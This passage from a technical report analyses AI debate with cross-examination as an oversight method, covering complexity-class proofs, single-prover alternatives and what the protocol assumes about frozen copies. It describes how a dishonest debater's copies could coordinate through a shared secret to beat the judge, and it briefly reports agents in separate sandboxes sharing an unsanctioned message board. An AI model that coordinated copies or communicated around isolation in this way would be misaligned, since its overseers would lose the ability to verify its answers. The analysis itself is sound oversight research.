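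Cross-examination also resembles asking a language model the same question several times and taking the majority answer, which is a common way of getting more reliable answers. The difference is that cross-examination restores the debater to a moment before the challenge. Suppose the honest debater has challenged the overflow, and somebody then asks the live opponent ten times which displacement it meant. It might well say "the ice and the air" all ten times, but the vote would be worthless because every answer would come after the challenge.

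Voting also discards the minority answers. If six copies answer "only the ice" and four answer "the ice and the air", a vote returns "only the ice". The honest debater might quote one of the other four answers to show that the opponent never settled on a meaning.

Police often question witnesses separately so that they can't adjust their stories to each other, and frozen copies are isolated in a similar way. Two honest witnesses may still disagree because they saw different things or remember them differently, but two copies from the same moment have exactly the same information. If the copies disagree, the cause must be randomness in how the model generates answers, which is most likely to matter when the model has no settled answer to the question.

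Witnesses can also defeat separate questioning by agreeing on a story beforehand. A debater can likewise decide how it will answer every question before the system copies it. But this commits it to one story, which is what the honest debater wanted. If the conclusion is false, a fully worked-out story that supports it must contain a false step, and the dishonest debater can no longer move that step when the honest debater gets close to it.

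## Why frozen copies raise the reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination raises the reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, but they link to a proof instead of printing it. The proof below is a reconstruction. It uses a problem in which the evidence for a yes-answer is far too long for any transcript, but Alice's frozen copies can answer a question about any part of it.

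### A formula with $10^{30}$ clauses

The problem is succinct satisfiability, the earlier example for NEXP. The formula is a long list of clauses, each joining three variables with "or". Some of the variables may have a "not" in front, as in "$x_5$ or not $x_9$ or $x_{12}$". An assignment gives every variable the value true or false, and it satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. The task is to decide whether a satisfying assignment exists. In the succinct version, the input is a small circuit $C$ that takes a clause number $j$ and outputs clause $j$, so the list is never written out. If clause numbers are 100 bits long, the circuit might have a few thousand gates, while the formula has about $10^{30}$ clauses.

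Every NEXP problem reduces to this one in polynomial time. A yes-answer to a NEXP problem has an exponentially long proof, which a machine can check in exponential time. The reduction uses one variable for each bit of the proof and for each bit of the machine's memory at each step. The clauses require that the machine starts correctly, that each step follows from the one before, and that the machine accepts. Each step changes only a small area of memory, so each clause needs only a few variables. The same pattern of clauses repeats throughout the run, so a small circuit can produce any clause on demand.

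Alice says that the formula is satisfiable and Bob says that it isn't. The debate goes as follows:

1. The system saves Alice's state after she has read the question, before Bob says anything.
2. Bob names a clause number $j$.
3. The judge runs $C$ on $j$ to find out which three variables the clause contains.
4. The judge asks three separate copies of Alice for the values of these variables, one variable per copy.
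5. Alice wins if the values make the clause true, and Bob wins if they make it false.

Suppose for now that a copy always gives the same answer to the same question. Then Alice's copies define a table with one value for each variable. Every entry is fixed before Bob speaks, even though nobody writes the table down.

If the formula is satisfiable, Alice chooses a satisfying assignment, her copies answer from it, and she wins whichever clause Bob names. If the formula is not satisfiable, every assignment makes at least one clause false. Bob names a clause that Alice's assignment makes false, the copies answer from that assignment without knowing which clause he named, and he wins. So the honest debater can always force the right verdict, and the judge only has to run one small circuit and read three bits.

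Bob needs to know Alice's table to find the false clause. In the theory, Bob has unlimited computing power, so he can question her copies about every variable before he moves. Barnes and colleagues assume instead that he already knows how she would answer, because the two debaters are copies of each other.

Each copy must hear about only one variable, because a copy asked for all three could choose values that make the clause true. The live Alice could do the same after hearing Bob's choice, and she would then win on every formula, including unsatisfiable ones.

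For example, suppose the clauses require that $x_1$ is true, that each variable implies the next, and that the last variable is false. (Clauses this short can repeat a literal to reach three.) No assignment satisfies all of these clauses. If Alice's table starts with true and ends with false, it must switch somewhere, say between $x_{57}$ and $x_{58}$. Bob names the clause "$x_{57}$ implies $x_{58}$". The live Alice would say that both variables are true, but her copies have to answer true for $x_{57}$ and false for $x_{58}$.

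Bob could win this particular debate without copies. He could ask the live Alice for the value of the middle variable and keep halving the stretch between a true variable and a false one, with all of her answers on the record. This works because the variables form a line. In general, clauses connect variables from all over the formula, so Bob cannot search this way.

### Copies that answer at random

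If copies answer with some randomness, the judge can ask $k$ fresh copies for the value of each of the clause's three variables. Alice wins only if all $k$ answers agree for each variable and the resulting values make the clause true.

Now consider the majority table, which gives each variable the answer that Alice's copies are more likely to give. (For an exact tie, either answer will do.) If the formula is unsatisfiable, this table makes some clause false, and Bob names that clause. To escape, Alice needs at least one of the three variables to come out with its minority value $k$ times in a row. The copies are independent, and each gives the minority value with probability at most 1/2, so for any one variable this happens with probability at most $2^{-k}$. With three variables:

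$$P(\text{Alice escapes}) \le 3 \cdot 2^{-k}$$

For $k = 10$, this is about 0.3%, and the judge reads 30 one-bit answers. For $k = 20$, it is about three in a million. The calculation is original to this report, and the bound is slightly loose. For any $k$ of at least 2, Alice does best by answering at random on only one of the three variables, which gives her a chance of exactly $2^{-k}$. Randomising on the others too makes her more likely to contradict herself.

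A majority vote would be much worse than requiring agreement. If every copy flipped a fair coin, the majority value of each variable would be a coin flip too, and a clause with three different variables would be true with probability 7/8.

If the judge requires complete agreement, an honest Alice can lose because her copies make mistakes. If each copy errs 1% of the time, she has about a 26% chance of at least one mistake in 30 answers, which loses her the debate. The judge could allow one dissenting answer in each set of ten. Her risk of losing then falls to about 1.3%, while a dishonest Alice's chance of escaping detection rises to at most 3.2%. This compromise isn't necessary for the theorem, because an honest Alice makes no mistakes under optimal play.

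### Solving the long computation

The same idea lets debate handle the $2^n$-step computation that ordinary debate could not. In ordinary debate, the dishonest debater could describe the halfway state vaguely, then choose what the description meant after seeing which half was challenged.

Barnes and colleagues have the honest debater ask, "What is bit $i$ of the state at time $t$?" The copy that answers has no information from after the start of the game. With $n = 100$ and a state of $10^{30}$ bits, specifying $i$ and $t$ takes only about 200 bits, but a table of all the answers would have around $10^{60}$ entries.

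Suppose that for each time $t$, the dishonest debater has one exact state $S_t$ in mind, and its copies give the corresponding bits more than half the time. The honest debater can then play as though the opponent had written out every $S_t$ in advance. The claimed final state is wrong, so if the table begins with the true starting state and ends with the claimed one, it must include at least one step that the machine would not take. (If either end doesn't match, the honest debater can ask for a bit that differs.)

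When the dishonest debater gives vague descriptions $U$, $V$ and $W$ of the states at times $i$, $(i+j)/2$ and $j$, the honest debater looks up the exact states for those times, so that only one reading of $V$ counts, and then challenges the half that contains the wrong step.

After $n$ rounds, the dispute is about a single step, from time $t$ to time $t+1$. The dishonest debater has to state the few bits involved, and has two options:

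- It can give the bits from $S_t$ and $S_{t+1}$. The judge can then see that the machine would not take this step.
- It can change at least one bit to make the step look right. The honest debater then asks copies from the start of the game for that bit until one contradicts the new value.

The writeup labels this "Case 1" but doesn't list a second case. A second case is hardly necessary for single bits, because one of the two answers always has a probability of at least one half. In an exact tie, the honest debater can treat either answer as the committed one, since repeated questions will almost certainly produce both.

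The halving is no longer essential, because an honest debater who knows the whole table can name the wrong step straight away, just as Bob names a clause. However, halving fits the recursive rules the team was already using for other arguments.

This example only gets debate to EXP, because the input determines each of the machine's exponentially many steps. In a NEXP problem, the table also contains a proof, which Alice is free to choose. Either debater can answer an EXP problem from the machine's real run, but in a NEXP problem only the side arguing for yes is guaranteed to have a table that supports its answer.

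### Whether debate can go beyond NEXP

The protocol shows that debate with frozen copies can decide every problem in NEXP. Whether it can decide problems outside NEXP depends on whose copies answer questions and when they were frozen. The bounds derived here are original and assume that copies answer deterministically and that each debater knows the other's table.

Suppose that only Alice's copies can answer questions. An algorithm can guess her table, which has exponentially many entries, and then solve the rest of the game by the backtracking search that gave the PSPACE limit. Whenever the judge would question a copy, the algorithm looks up the answer in the table. This takes exponential time, and Alice can force a win exactly when the search shows a win for her with some table. NEXP is the class of problems that can be solved by guessing an exponentially long object and checking it in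 exponential time, so the reach in this case is exactly NEXP. The reach is the same if Alice is also frozen at later moments, because the algorithm can guess a separate table for every possible transcript up to each of those moments, and the total size of the tables is still exponential.

If only Bob's copies answer, the reach is coNEXP, the class of problems whose no-answers have exponentially long proofs. One such problem is whether a succinctly described formula is unsatisfiable. The 2020 rules let each debater question the other's copies, so debates under rules like these can settle problems from both NEXP and coNEXP. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, the reach is larger than NEXP.

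It grows again if the tables come in turn. Suppose that Alice's copies date from the start and Bob's from his first reply, by which time he knows her entire table. They can then debate questions of the following form: is there a table $A$ such that, for every table $B$, some exponential-time test accepts the pair? The debate goes like this:

1. Alice commits to $A$.
2. Bob commits to $B$, together with a complete record of the test rejecting $A$ and $B$.
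3. Alice names one place where Bob's record goes wrong.
4. The judge asks copies of both debaters for the few entries needed to check that place.

If the answer is yes, Alice can choose an $A$ that passes the test with every $B$, so Bob's record of a rejection must contain an error, and she names it. If the answer is no, then whatever $A$ she chose, Bob can find a $B$ that makes the test reject, so his record is correct and she has no error to name. Problems of this form make up the class $\text{NEXP}^{\text{NP}}$, which contains both NEXP and coNEXP.

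Each further table can add another "there is" or "for every", much as each statement did in the original debates. With polynomially many tables, the backtracking search has to store exponentially large objects, so the upper limit is EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.

Complexity theorists had studied a closely related model long before anyone proposed AI debate. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, analysed games in which two arbitrarily powerful players argue for yes and no before a polynomial-time referee. They asked how the players' information and memory affect the class of questions that the referee can settle. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, surveys the answers:

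| What the players see and remember | What the referee can settle |
|---|---|
| Both see every move | PSPACE |
| The referee may hide moves, but both players remember everything they did and saw | EXP |
| Only the player arguing for yes forgets | NEXP |
| Only the player arguing for no forgets | coNEXP |
| Both forget | A class that the 1995 paper pins down almost exactly |

Hidden moves alone let the referee decide only problems in EXP, because a player who remembers its earlier answers can fit the next one to them and never has to commit to a full table of answers. To reach NEXP, the debater must also forget its earlier answers, so the system resets each copy after a single question.

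These results agree with the one-sided bounds, but they don't prove the claim about cross-examination, because they are for a different model. In that model, each player draws a complete strategy at random before the game. This draw determines all of the player's answers, and the opponent doesn't see it. In cross-examination, frozen copies each make their own random choices, and Bob knows how likely each answer is.

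Frozen copies also resemble a team whose members can't talk to each other. *Constraint Logic*, a framework for classifying games by difficulty, puts two-player games of polynomial length at PSPACE and team games with hidden information at NEXP. If the number of moves is unlimited, no algorithm can solve every team game. Demaine and Heroor (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, make the same distinction between limited and unlimited team games. NEXP is smaller than the class above because a player in a game of polynomial length sees only a polynomial amount of information. The turn-by-turn protocol lets a debater react to the opponent's whole table, which takes exponentially many private questions. With only polynomially many questions, that protocol would no longer work as described.

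### What a formal statement would have to specify

Barnes and colleagues link to a proof in a separate document, *Complexity theory of team games without secrets*. One reader found the writeup hard to parse and asked for a more formal statement of the theorem, using only terms from a complexity textbook. No reply appears in the thread.

The result is thinly documented, though people often cite it in discussions of debate. The lower bound doesn't depend on the document, since anyone can check the protocol for succinct satisfiability directly. A formal statement would be most useful for defining the model. It would have to specify whose copies answer, when the system froze them, how their random choices are related, and how much each debater knows about the other's answers. Small changes to these rules can change the reach from NEXP to coNEXP or a larger class, so "debate with cross-examination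 equals NEXP" is incomplete unless the rules are stated.

### A ranking of proposals by their reach

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, July 2020) lists several methods for training safe AI systems by the largest complexity class each had been shown to reach. Hubinger counts a method as reaching a class if a polynomial-time human can run it in a way that makes every optimal model answer correctly. The human can ask the model questions during training.

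| Class | Methods listed there |
|---|---|
| P | Imitation learning, in which a model copies what a human would do |
| PSPACE | Debate; amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a human who can ask the model sub-questions; recursive reward modelling, in which trained models help a human evaluate others |
| EXP | Market making, in which one model predicts what a human will conclude and another looks for arguments that change the prediction |
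| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R (everything a computer can decide, given unlimited time and memory) | Amplification and market making with pointers, which are short labels that stand for texts of any length |

These are all lower bounds, so a method may be stronger than its place in the list suggests, and its place partly reflects how hard people had looked for a good strategy. The list was out of date within a week, when a commenter showed that amplification reaches EXP by breaking a long computation into questions such as "Does cell $x$ have value $y$ at time $t$?", each of which can be answered from a few answers about earlier times. Frozen copies answer almost the same questions in the solution to the long computation. Ordinary debate can't move up the list, because the backtracking search proves that it can't go beyond PSPACE.

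### Does it matter what unattainable players would do?

The comments on Hubinger's list include an objection to comparing methods this way. We can't build machines that solve problems outside P, at least not at any useful scale, but the theorems imply that optimal models trained by these methods would solve such problems. So we can't build the optimal models, and safety arguments about optimal models don't show that the models we actually build are safe.

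For ordinary debate, the objection assumes that P is smaller than PSPACE, which nobody has proved. The objection is stronger against cross-examination, because NEXP provably contains problems outside P. Alice would need to find a satisfying assignment for a formula with $10^{30}$ clauses, and Bob would need to find the one clause that a false assignment fails to satisfy.

One commenter replied that people can't solve everything in P either. A person can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P. The same person can work out whether a formula with fewer than ten clauses is satisfiable, although the general problem is NP-complete (as hard as anything in NP). Complexity classes describe how the work grows with the size of the question, whereas people and machines have fixed limits. Another commenter, discussing wind turbine design, made the similar point that an AI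 system might be valuable because it invents a fast algorithm people hadn't got round to writing, not because it exceeds P.

These replies weaken the first premise, but they also make it less clear what we can infer about a real system from a complexity class. A more direct defence was that theorems about the optimum are useful even if no model reaches it. The commenter who gave the ten-clause example trusts reinforcement learning algorithms more when they have a proof of convergence to the best policy, although such proofs assume infinite data and computing power. Hubinger described his proofs as "something like analogies" for how powerful the methods are. Asked about the objection, he agreed that arguments about optimal models don't necessarily carry over to real ones. He didn't think this necessarily counted against a method, which would just need other guarantees that hold away from the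 optimum.

An analogy is more useful if the proof works the way the method is supposed to work in practice. The commenter who defended theorems about the optimum found the proofs in Hubinger's list less convincing than the original proof for debate, because they simulate a Turing machine step by step, and nobody expects a trained model to reason like that. In the original proof, the debaters narrow down a disagreement, as people do in real debates.

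By that standard, the proof for cross-examination is fairly realistic about commitment. Alice must settle her answers before she knows which clause Bob will name, just as the dishonest debater in the iceberg debate must settle what "displacement" means before knowing which step is under attack. The table is less realistic. If it has only a million entries, Alice can save it in a file, and the judge can look up three of them without questioning any copies. If it has $10^{30}$ entries and no pattern, no real debater could answer from it consistently. Frozen copies are most likely to help when the full set of answers is too long to write out but a model can work out any one of them the same way each time.

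## Competing debaters compared with isolated cooperating provers

Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that a judge can settle any problem in NEXP without opposing debaters. In their setting, a polynomial-time verifier (complexity theory's name for the judge) questions two provers, who are as powerful as debaters but both want the verifier to accept. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questioning starts, so neither can fit its answers to what the other has heard. MIP (multi-prover interactive proofs) is the class of problems that a verifier can settle this way with only a small chance of error. Their theorem is that MIP = NEXP.

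Frozen copies of a debater are isolated from each other much as cooperating provers are. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that a single prover has the same power as several isolated ones if the verifier can restore it to earlier snapshots. To imitate isolated provers, the verifier labels each question with the number of the prover it is meant for and puts it to a snapshot that contains only that prover's earlier questions. Conversely, two isolated provers can imitate one rewindable prover, though a lie is then more likely to go undetected. Frozen copies of one system can therefore reach NEXP without an opponent, but the verifier then has to find the error itself instead of having an opponent point it out.

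### How a verifier finds errors alone

In the earlier example of a formula with $10^{30}$ clauses, without Bob to name a false clause, the verifier could pick a clause at random. But if the provers' table makes only one clause false, the verifier would find it about once in $10^{30}$ attempts.

The 1991 verifier makes errors easier to find by spreading them out. It works in a finite field, such as the remainders after division by a prime. True and false become 1 and 0, "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$, and "not $x$" becomes $1-x$. The provers have to extend their table to a polynomial of low degree, which also has values at points other than 0s and 1s. A table with $2^{100}$ entries becomes a polynomial in 100 variables, and in a field of a million elements, two different polynomials of this kind agree on at most 0.01% of points. One wrong entry therefore changes the extended table almost everywhere.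 The verifier has one prover show that a weighted sum of the errors in all the clauses is zero. Each round replaces one variable in the sum with a random field element, until the claim depends only on the table's values at a few random points. The verifier gets these values from the other prover, who hasn't heard the earlier rounds, and uses more random questions to test that the answers come from a low-degree polynomial.

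Aydınlıoğlu and Bach (2016), in *Affine Relativization*, call this step gap amplification and regard it as the theorem's real content. Picking a random clause already separates true claims from false ones, but by a gap of only 1 in $10^{30}$. The polynomials widen the gap enough for a verifier to detect.

The two routes to NEXP therefore rest on different assumptions. The verifier will still catch isolated provers if both lie according to a plan they made together. In a debate, checking the clause Bob names proves nothing unless he wants to win and knows Alice's answers well enough to choose the right clause. This assumption is much stronger, but it lets the judge evaluate just one clause without handling any polynomials.

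### Irving's argument for competition

In June 2025, Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute argued that debate needs the stronger assumption because its judge is a person. The argument goes as follows:

1. A human judge behaves like an oracle, a black box that anyone can question but nobody can inspect. We can ask a person whether a paragraph is misleading, but we can't write out their judgement as a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates.
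2. The polynomial encoding needs those gates. It replaces each one with a polynomial and evaluates the result at arbitrary field elements. A person can judge a paragraph stored as 0s and 1s, but there is no paragraph whose first bit is 5.
3. A theorem that depends on the encoding may therefore fail when everyone can consult the same oracle. A theorem that stays true whatever the oracle is said to relativise. Results about interactive proofs should relativise if they are to tell us anything about human judges.
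4. Debate doesn't use the encoding. The judge only evaluates an expression at true-or-false values that the debaters have chosen. If the expression includes a question to a person, the judge asks that person.

The second step doesn't mean that the polynomial fails to exist. If $O$ answers yes-or-no questions of $m$ bits, its extension is

$$\hat{O}(x) = \sum_{b \in \{0,1\}^m} O(b) \prod_{i=1}^{m} \big(x_i b_i + (1-x_i)(1-b_i)\big)$$

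When $x$ consists of 0s and 1s, every term vanishes except the one with $b = x$, and the formula returns the oracle's answer. At other points, all $2^m$ terms generally contribute. For 100-bit questions, a single value could depend on about $10^{30}$ human judgements. A prover with unlimited computing power could add them up, but the verifier could not check the total.

Irving and Marshall compare what each class requires with and without the encoding:

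| Class | With the polynomial encoding | With any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover, who may be dishonest | Two competing debaters |
| NEXP | Two provers, who may collude but can't communicate | Two competing debaters who can question each other's copies |

Complexity theorists had long known the result in the first row. Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, observed that debate equals PSPACE relative to every oracle, if a PSPACE machine's oracle queries count towards its memory. A single prover can also reach PSPACE when there is no oracle, but relative to a random oracle it fails to do so with probability 1.

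They also found that the judge can't skip most of the transcript once there is an oracle. Without an oracle, a judge who reads a constant number of bits can decide everything in PSPACE. With a random oracle, $n^k$ bits are too few for any fixed $k$, because the debaters may dispute how the oracle answers a question of $n^{2k}$ bits, and the judge can't ask a question it hasn't read. The earlier estimate that 20 or so bits are enough would fail for the same reason if the disputed gate were a person's judgement, since that person has to read whatever they are judging.

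A simple example shows what goes wrong in the second row. Suppose two isolated provers claim that a certain person would reject every one of the $2^{100}$ possible 100-bit messages, when in fact the person would accept exactly one. Isolating the provers doesn't help, because both can answer as if there were no exception, and their answers will agree. A verifier who asks the person a million questions will notice the lie only if one of them is about that message. If the verifier is no more likely to try that message than any other, the chance of this is about $10^{-24}$. In a debate, Bob names the message and the judge asks the person about it once.

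### A heuristic, and the length of questions

Irving and Marshall call the third step a heuristic. They haven't defined "non-relativising" exactly, and they would welcome an application that broke the rule, since techniques that don't relativise are often stronger. They also limit the rule to cases where the verifier is something like a person, because the encoding is available when the verifier is an ordinary program. A result can also relativise without being useful, because an oracle that everyone can consult represents the limits of human judgement but not those of the debaters.

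Complexity theorists have defined what it means for a theorem about complexity classes to relativise. Aydınlıoğlu and Bach extend the usual set of logical gates with one that computes an arbitrary function. A statement relativises if it stays true whatever function that gate computes. The heuristic, however, lacks a rule for deciding which parts of an oversight problem to treat as that gate. A calculator used by the judge clearly shouldn't count as one, but it's unclear whether a written policy that the judge applies should.

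The NEXP row also depends on how long the questions to the oracle may be. Aaronson and Wigderson say that a theorem algebrises if it still holds when the verifier can query the oracle's polynomial extension as well as the oracle itself. Guan and colleagues list both single-prover PSPACE and MIP = NEXP as algebrising, but Aydınlıoğlu and Bach point out that MIP = NEXP does so only if the questions have polynomial length. Otherwise, a machine that runs for exponential time could write an exponentially long question, which the verifier couldn't even copy out. Aydınlıoğlu and Bach think the restriction matters little, because they know of no result that uses MIP = NEXP and would fail under it.

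When the oracle is a person, isolated provers can still lie successfully even if the questions are short. In the example above, every message has only 100 bits and the lie still succeeds, because nobody can query the person's polynomial extension. Debate also needs short questions. If a clause depended on the oracle's answer to an exponentially long question, Bob could name the clause, but the judge couldn't ask anyone the question. So frozen copies reach NEXP "relative to any oracle" only if the questions have polynomial length. This limit doesn't matter in practice, because no person could read a longer question.

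### Single provers and computations that tolerate errors

The most serious challenge to the case for competition is that one prover may be enough when the task can tolerate some errors. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. The output may depend on every oracle answer being right, in which case the verifier would have to check them all. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) avoids this limit by restricting the computation or the oracle.

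Their first restriction is robustness. A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are changed. In the simplest of their protocols:

1. The prover runs the computation, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list.
2. It proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that it knows a list with this fingerprint for which the computation gives the claimed output.
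3. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ random entries. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

The fingerprint does the job of a frozen copy, since it fixes all the answers before the prover learns which ones the verifier will check. If the claimed output is false, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers must be wrong, so the chance that the random checks miss all of them is at most

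$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} \le e^{-2} \approx 13.5\%$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the verifier asks 200 questions, however long the list is. Repeating the checks lowers the risk further.

This works only if a lie has to be widespread. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes, and an output that one mistake could overturn doesn't mean much. Where redundancy is missing, they suggest adding it, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But their opening example is a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, and redundancy doesn't make that task robust in any useful way. Suppose the contract has 10,000 passages, one of them bad, and nine lawyers vote on each. The prover has to falsify only five of the 90,000 votes to pass the contract. The computation tolerates four changed votes,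 so $\varepsilon$ is 4/90,000 and the verifier would need 45,000 checks, which is more work than having one lawyer read all 10,000 passages. A rival could point to the bad passage. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust and how to make redundancy precise.

Their second restriction requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at any field element. The verifier then needs to ask only one question, at a random point, even if the computation isn't robust. A database can meet this condition because someone who holds all of it can compute the extension, but a person acting as the oracle can't, so this result isn't a counterexample to Irving and Marshall's second step. In both cases the computation must also be small enough for the prover to do in polynomial time, which is far short of NEXP.

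Guan and colleagues keep the robustness condition but replace the fingerprint with rewinding. The prover works out a long encoded record of the computation without sending it. To read any symbol of the record, the verifier restores the prover to its state just after finishing the record and asks for that symbol. This avoids cryptographic assumptions and is faster. When they converted an existing cryptographic proof system to use rewinding, the prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast.

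They also tested the method on handwritten digits, with a classifier like the judge in the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. Each computation showed the classifier many random sets of six pixels from one image and reported whether most of the resulting votes were for a given digit. The largest computation used 67 million sets. The verifier needed about 80 of them and, after a one-off preparation, ran in 12% of the time needed to run the computation directly. The prover, however, took about 60 times as long as the direct computation. Counting votes suits the method well because, when the majority is clear, a liar has to change a large share of the votes to change the result. The experiment shows that the method saves the verifier time on robust tasks, but it doesn't show whether the tasks people care about are robust.

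*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes another alternative to an honest opponent, which is to have the oracle sign each answer cryptographically. The prover can't forge a signature, so it can prove that every answer it used is genuine, and the verifier doesn't have to consult the oracle. This works for every computation, robust or not, as long as the signer is trustworthy and standard cryptographic assumptions hold. For the contract, however, a lawyer would have to read and sign off on all 10,000 passages, whereas debaters who can predict what the lawyer would say need to send only the disputed passage.

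## What the argument assumes about the copies

The NEXP protocol gives the right verdict only if Alice's copies can't coordinate once the questioning starts and share no plan hidden from Bob, and Bob knows how they will answer. An honest Alice also needs her copies to agree. Saving and restoring a model's state satisfies only some of these conditions.

### Copies that can't communicate

A plain language model is easy to isolate because it has no memory beyond the text in its input. An agent with tools is harder to isolate because one copy can leave a message in a file or on a website for the next one to read. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a summary of an inquiry with the evaluation organisation METR, Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes shared an unsanctioned message board around the time of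 the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Cross-examining such an agent would require removing its tools while it answers, or restoring every file and server they can reach.

A copy can also learn from the question itself. Barnes and colleagues need each answer to be independent of everything that happened between the freeze and the question, but the honest debater writes the question after seeing those events. Suppose the honest debater has challenged the claim that the tub overflows, and asks a copy, "When you say the tub overflows, does the displacement include the air?" The copy can guess that the overflow is under attack and choose the meaning that protects it. A neutral question about the displacement alone doesn't reveal the challenge, and since a leading question hurts the debater who asks it, both sides have a reason to word their questions carefully. The formal protocol doesn't have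 this problem because a copy asked for $x_{57}$ learns that Bob's clause contains $x_{57}$, but has to give the same answer for every clause that does.

### A rival who can predict the answers

Barnes told Filan that one can picture a debater with a whole tree of arguments in its head, while the other debater searches the tree for a faulty leaf. The second debater can do this only if it knows what is in the first one's head. Barnes and colleagues assume it does because the debaters are copies of each other.

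A commenter on their writeup doubted this. Suppose you race against a copy of yourself, each solving a different puzzle. You can see both puzzles, and even your copy's thoughts, but you would still spend all your time on your own puzzle and finish knowing little about the other. Debaters might likewise do better to study their own case than their opponent's.

The reply in the thread was that debaters could share activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) as well as weights. One network would do most of the computation for both sides and pass the results to two small output stages, or to a single stage run twice. Anything the network had computed for Alice would then be available to Bob.

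This would expose the conclusions that Alice has already reached. It wouldn't expose answers she works out only when asked, and with $10^{30}$ clauses to satisfy, nearly all of her answers are of that kind. Bob can get any one of them by questioning a copy, but he has to know which one to ask for. In the iceberg debate he would know, because the honest debater understands the physics and sees that the argument depends on one phrase. He can ask about that phrase without predicting anything. Prediction becomes essential when the argument has far more details than anyone could ask about. Even then, it doesn't help with a flaw that neither debater can find.

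Bob also has more reason to study Alice's case than the puzzle race suggests. In the formal protocol he has no case of his own and can win only by finding a fault in hers. The objection is stronger against the 2020 rules, under which both sides must build an argument.

### A secret that all the copies share

Isolated copies can still follow a common plan. Farina (2021) points out in *Correlated strategies and team coordination* that teammates who never communicate can feed a common signal, such as the time on a clock, into a random number generator to pick the same random plan. Frozen copies have a better signal, because they share everything Alice had in memory when the system saved her. If she wrote a random number in her private notes before the freeze, every copy has that number without Bob knowing it.

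That is enough to defeat the protocol. Take an unsatisfiable formula with $N$ clauses, and suppose that for each clause, some assignment breaks that clause and no other. The earlier chain is a formula of this kind: $x_1$ is true, each variable implies the next, and the last one is false. An assignment that is true up to some point and false from there on breaks exactly one clause, and Alice can put the break wherever she likes. She picks a clause at random, and all her copies answer from the assignment that breaks it. They never contradict each other, however many of them the judge asks. Bob knows how she made the choice but not how it came out, so he names the broken clause with probability $1/N$. Alice therefore wins a debate that she ought to lose with probability

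$$1 - \frac{1}{N}$$

The earlier bound of $3 \cdot 2^{-k}$ on Alice's chance of escape doesn't apply, because it assumed that each copy makes its own random choices. If the copies did choose independently, with each variable as likely to be true as before, each variable near the middle of the chain would be true about half the time, so Bob would name a clause there. If the judge then asked ten copies about each of the clause's two variables, Alice would escape only about three times in a million.

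Bob defends against the secret by questioning some copies before he names a clause. The copies all answer from the same assignment, so in the chain he can halve the range of clauses with each question. About 100 questions are enough for $10^{30}$ clauses.

For other formulas, questions barely help. One such formula describes a network of junctions with three links each, where every link is a true-or-false variable. The number of true links must be odd at one special junction and even at every other junction. (Each of these rules takes four clauses of three variables.) No assignment can satisfy all the rules, because they require the counts at all the junctions to add up to an odd number, but that sum includes every true link twice and so is always even. If the network is connected, Alice can satisfy all but one of the rules, and she can choose which junction breaks its rule.

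Suppose she picks at random which junction's rule to break, then picks at random from the assignments that break only that rule. Bob asks her copies about one link after another. As long as the links he hasn't asked about still connect all the junctions, the answers are fair coin flips wherever the broken rule is, so he learns nothing about its location. He makes progress only once he has asked about every link on the border of some region, because those answers together reveal whether the broken rule is inside.

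In a well-connected network, large regions have many border links. If every region with up to half of the junctions has at least one border link for every hundred junctions inside it, a million questions can close off at most 200 million junctions. In a network of $10^{30}$ junctions, Bob's chance of finding the broken rule is then at most about 2 in $10^{22}$.

With unlimited computing power, Bob could ask about every link, and the secret would be useless. A real Bob has limited computing power, so he needs rules that take the secret away. The rules could let him see everything Alice wrote before the freeze, including private notes, and could give each copy fresh random numbers. Barnes and colleagues include something similar in a version for human players, where debaters can write notes explaining what they mean that the opponent sees but the judge doesn't. Sharing activations might also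 expose a choice Alice made but didn't write down.

Cooperating provers can share such secrets without weakening the proof that MIP = NEXP, because the verifier looks for errors itself. Debate, however, relies on Bob to find the error, so it has to forbid secrets.

### Honest copies that disagree

An honest debater's copies may contradict each other by accident. Suppose each copy gives the usual answer 95% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten copies deviates is

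$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

The opponent can then show the judge that one answer and leave out the other nine. If the opponent asks five different questions ten times each, the chance of at least one deviation is 92%. Consistency would have to reach about 99.9% to bring the risk over ten attempts below 1%. A single deviation can lose the debate, because under the 2020 rules a debater caught lying or misleading should lose.

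Rewording a question adds to the risk. The rules limit how often a debater can repeat a question, but an opponent who keeps getting the same answer can try another wording. Copies might answer the two wordings differently even if the system always took the model's most probable answer, which would make them agree whenever they got exactly the same question.

One commenter described how an opponent could exploit this in a variant for human teams, where a team loses if two partners answer a yes-or-no question differently. The opponent could ask an obscure question, irrelevant to the debate, on which two honest partners may well disagree, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. If answers aren't limited to yes or no, somebody also has to decide whether "dog" and "canine" count as different answers.

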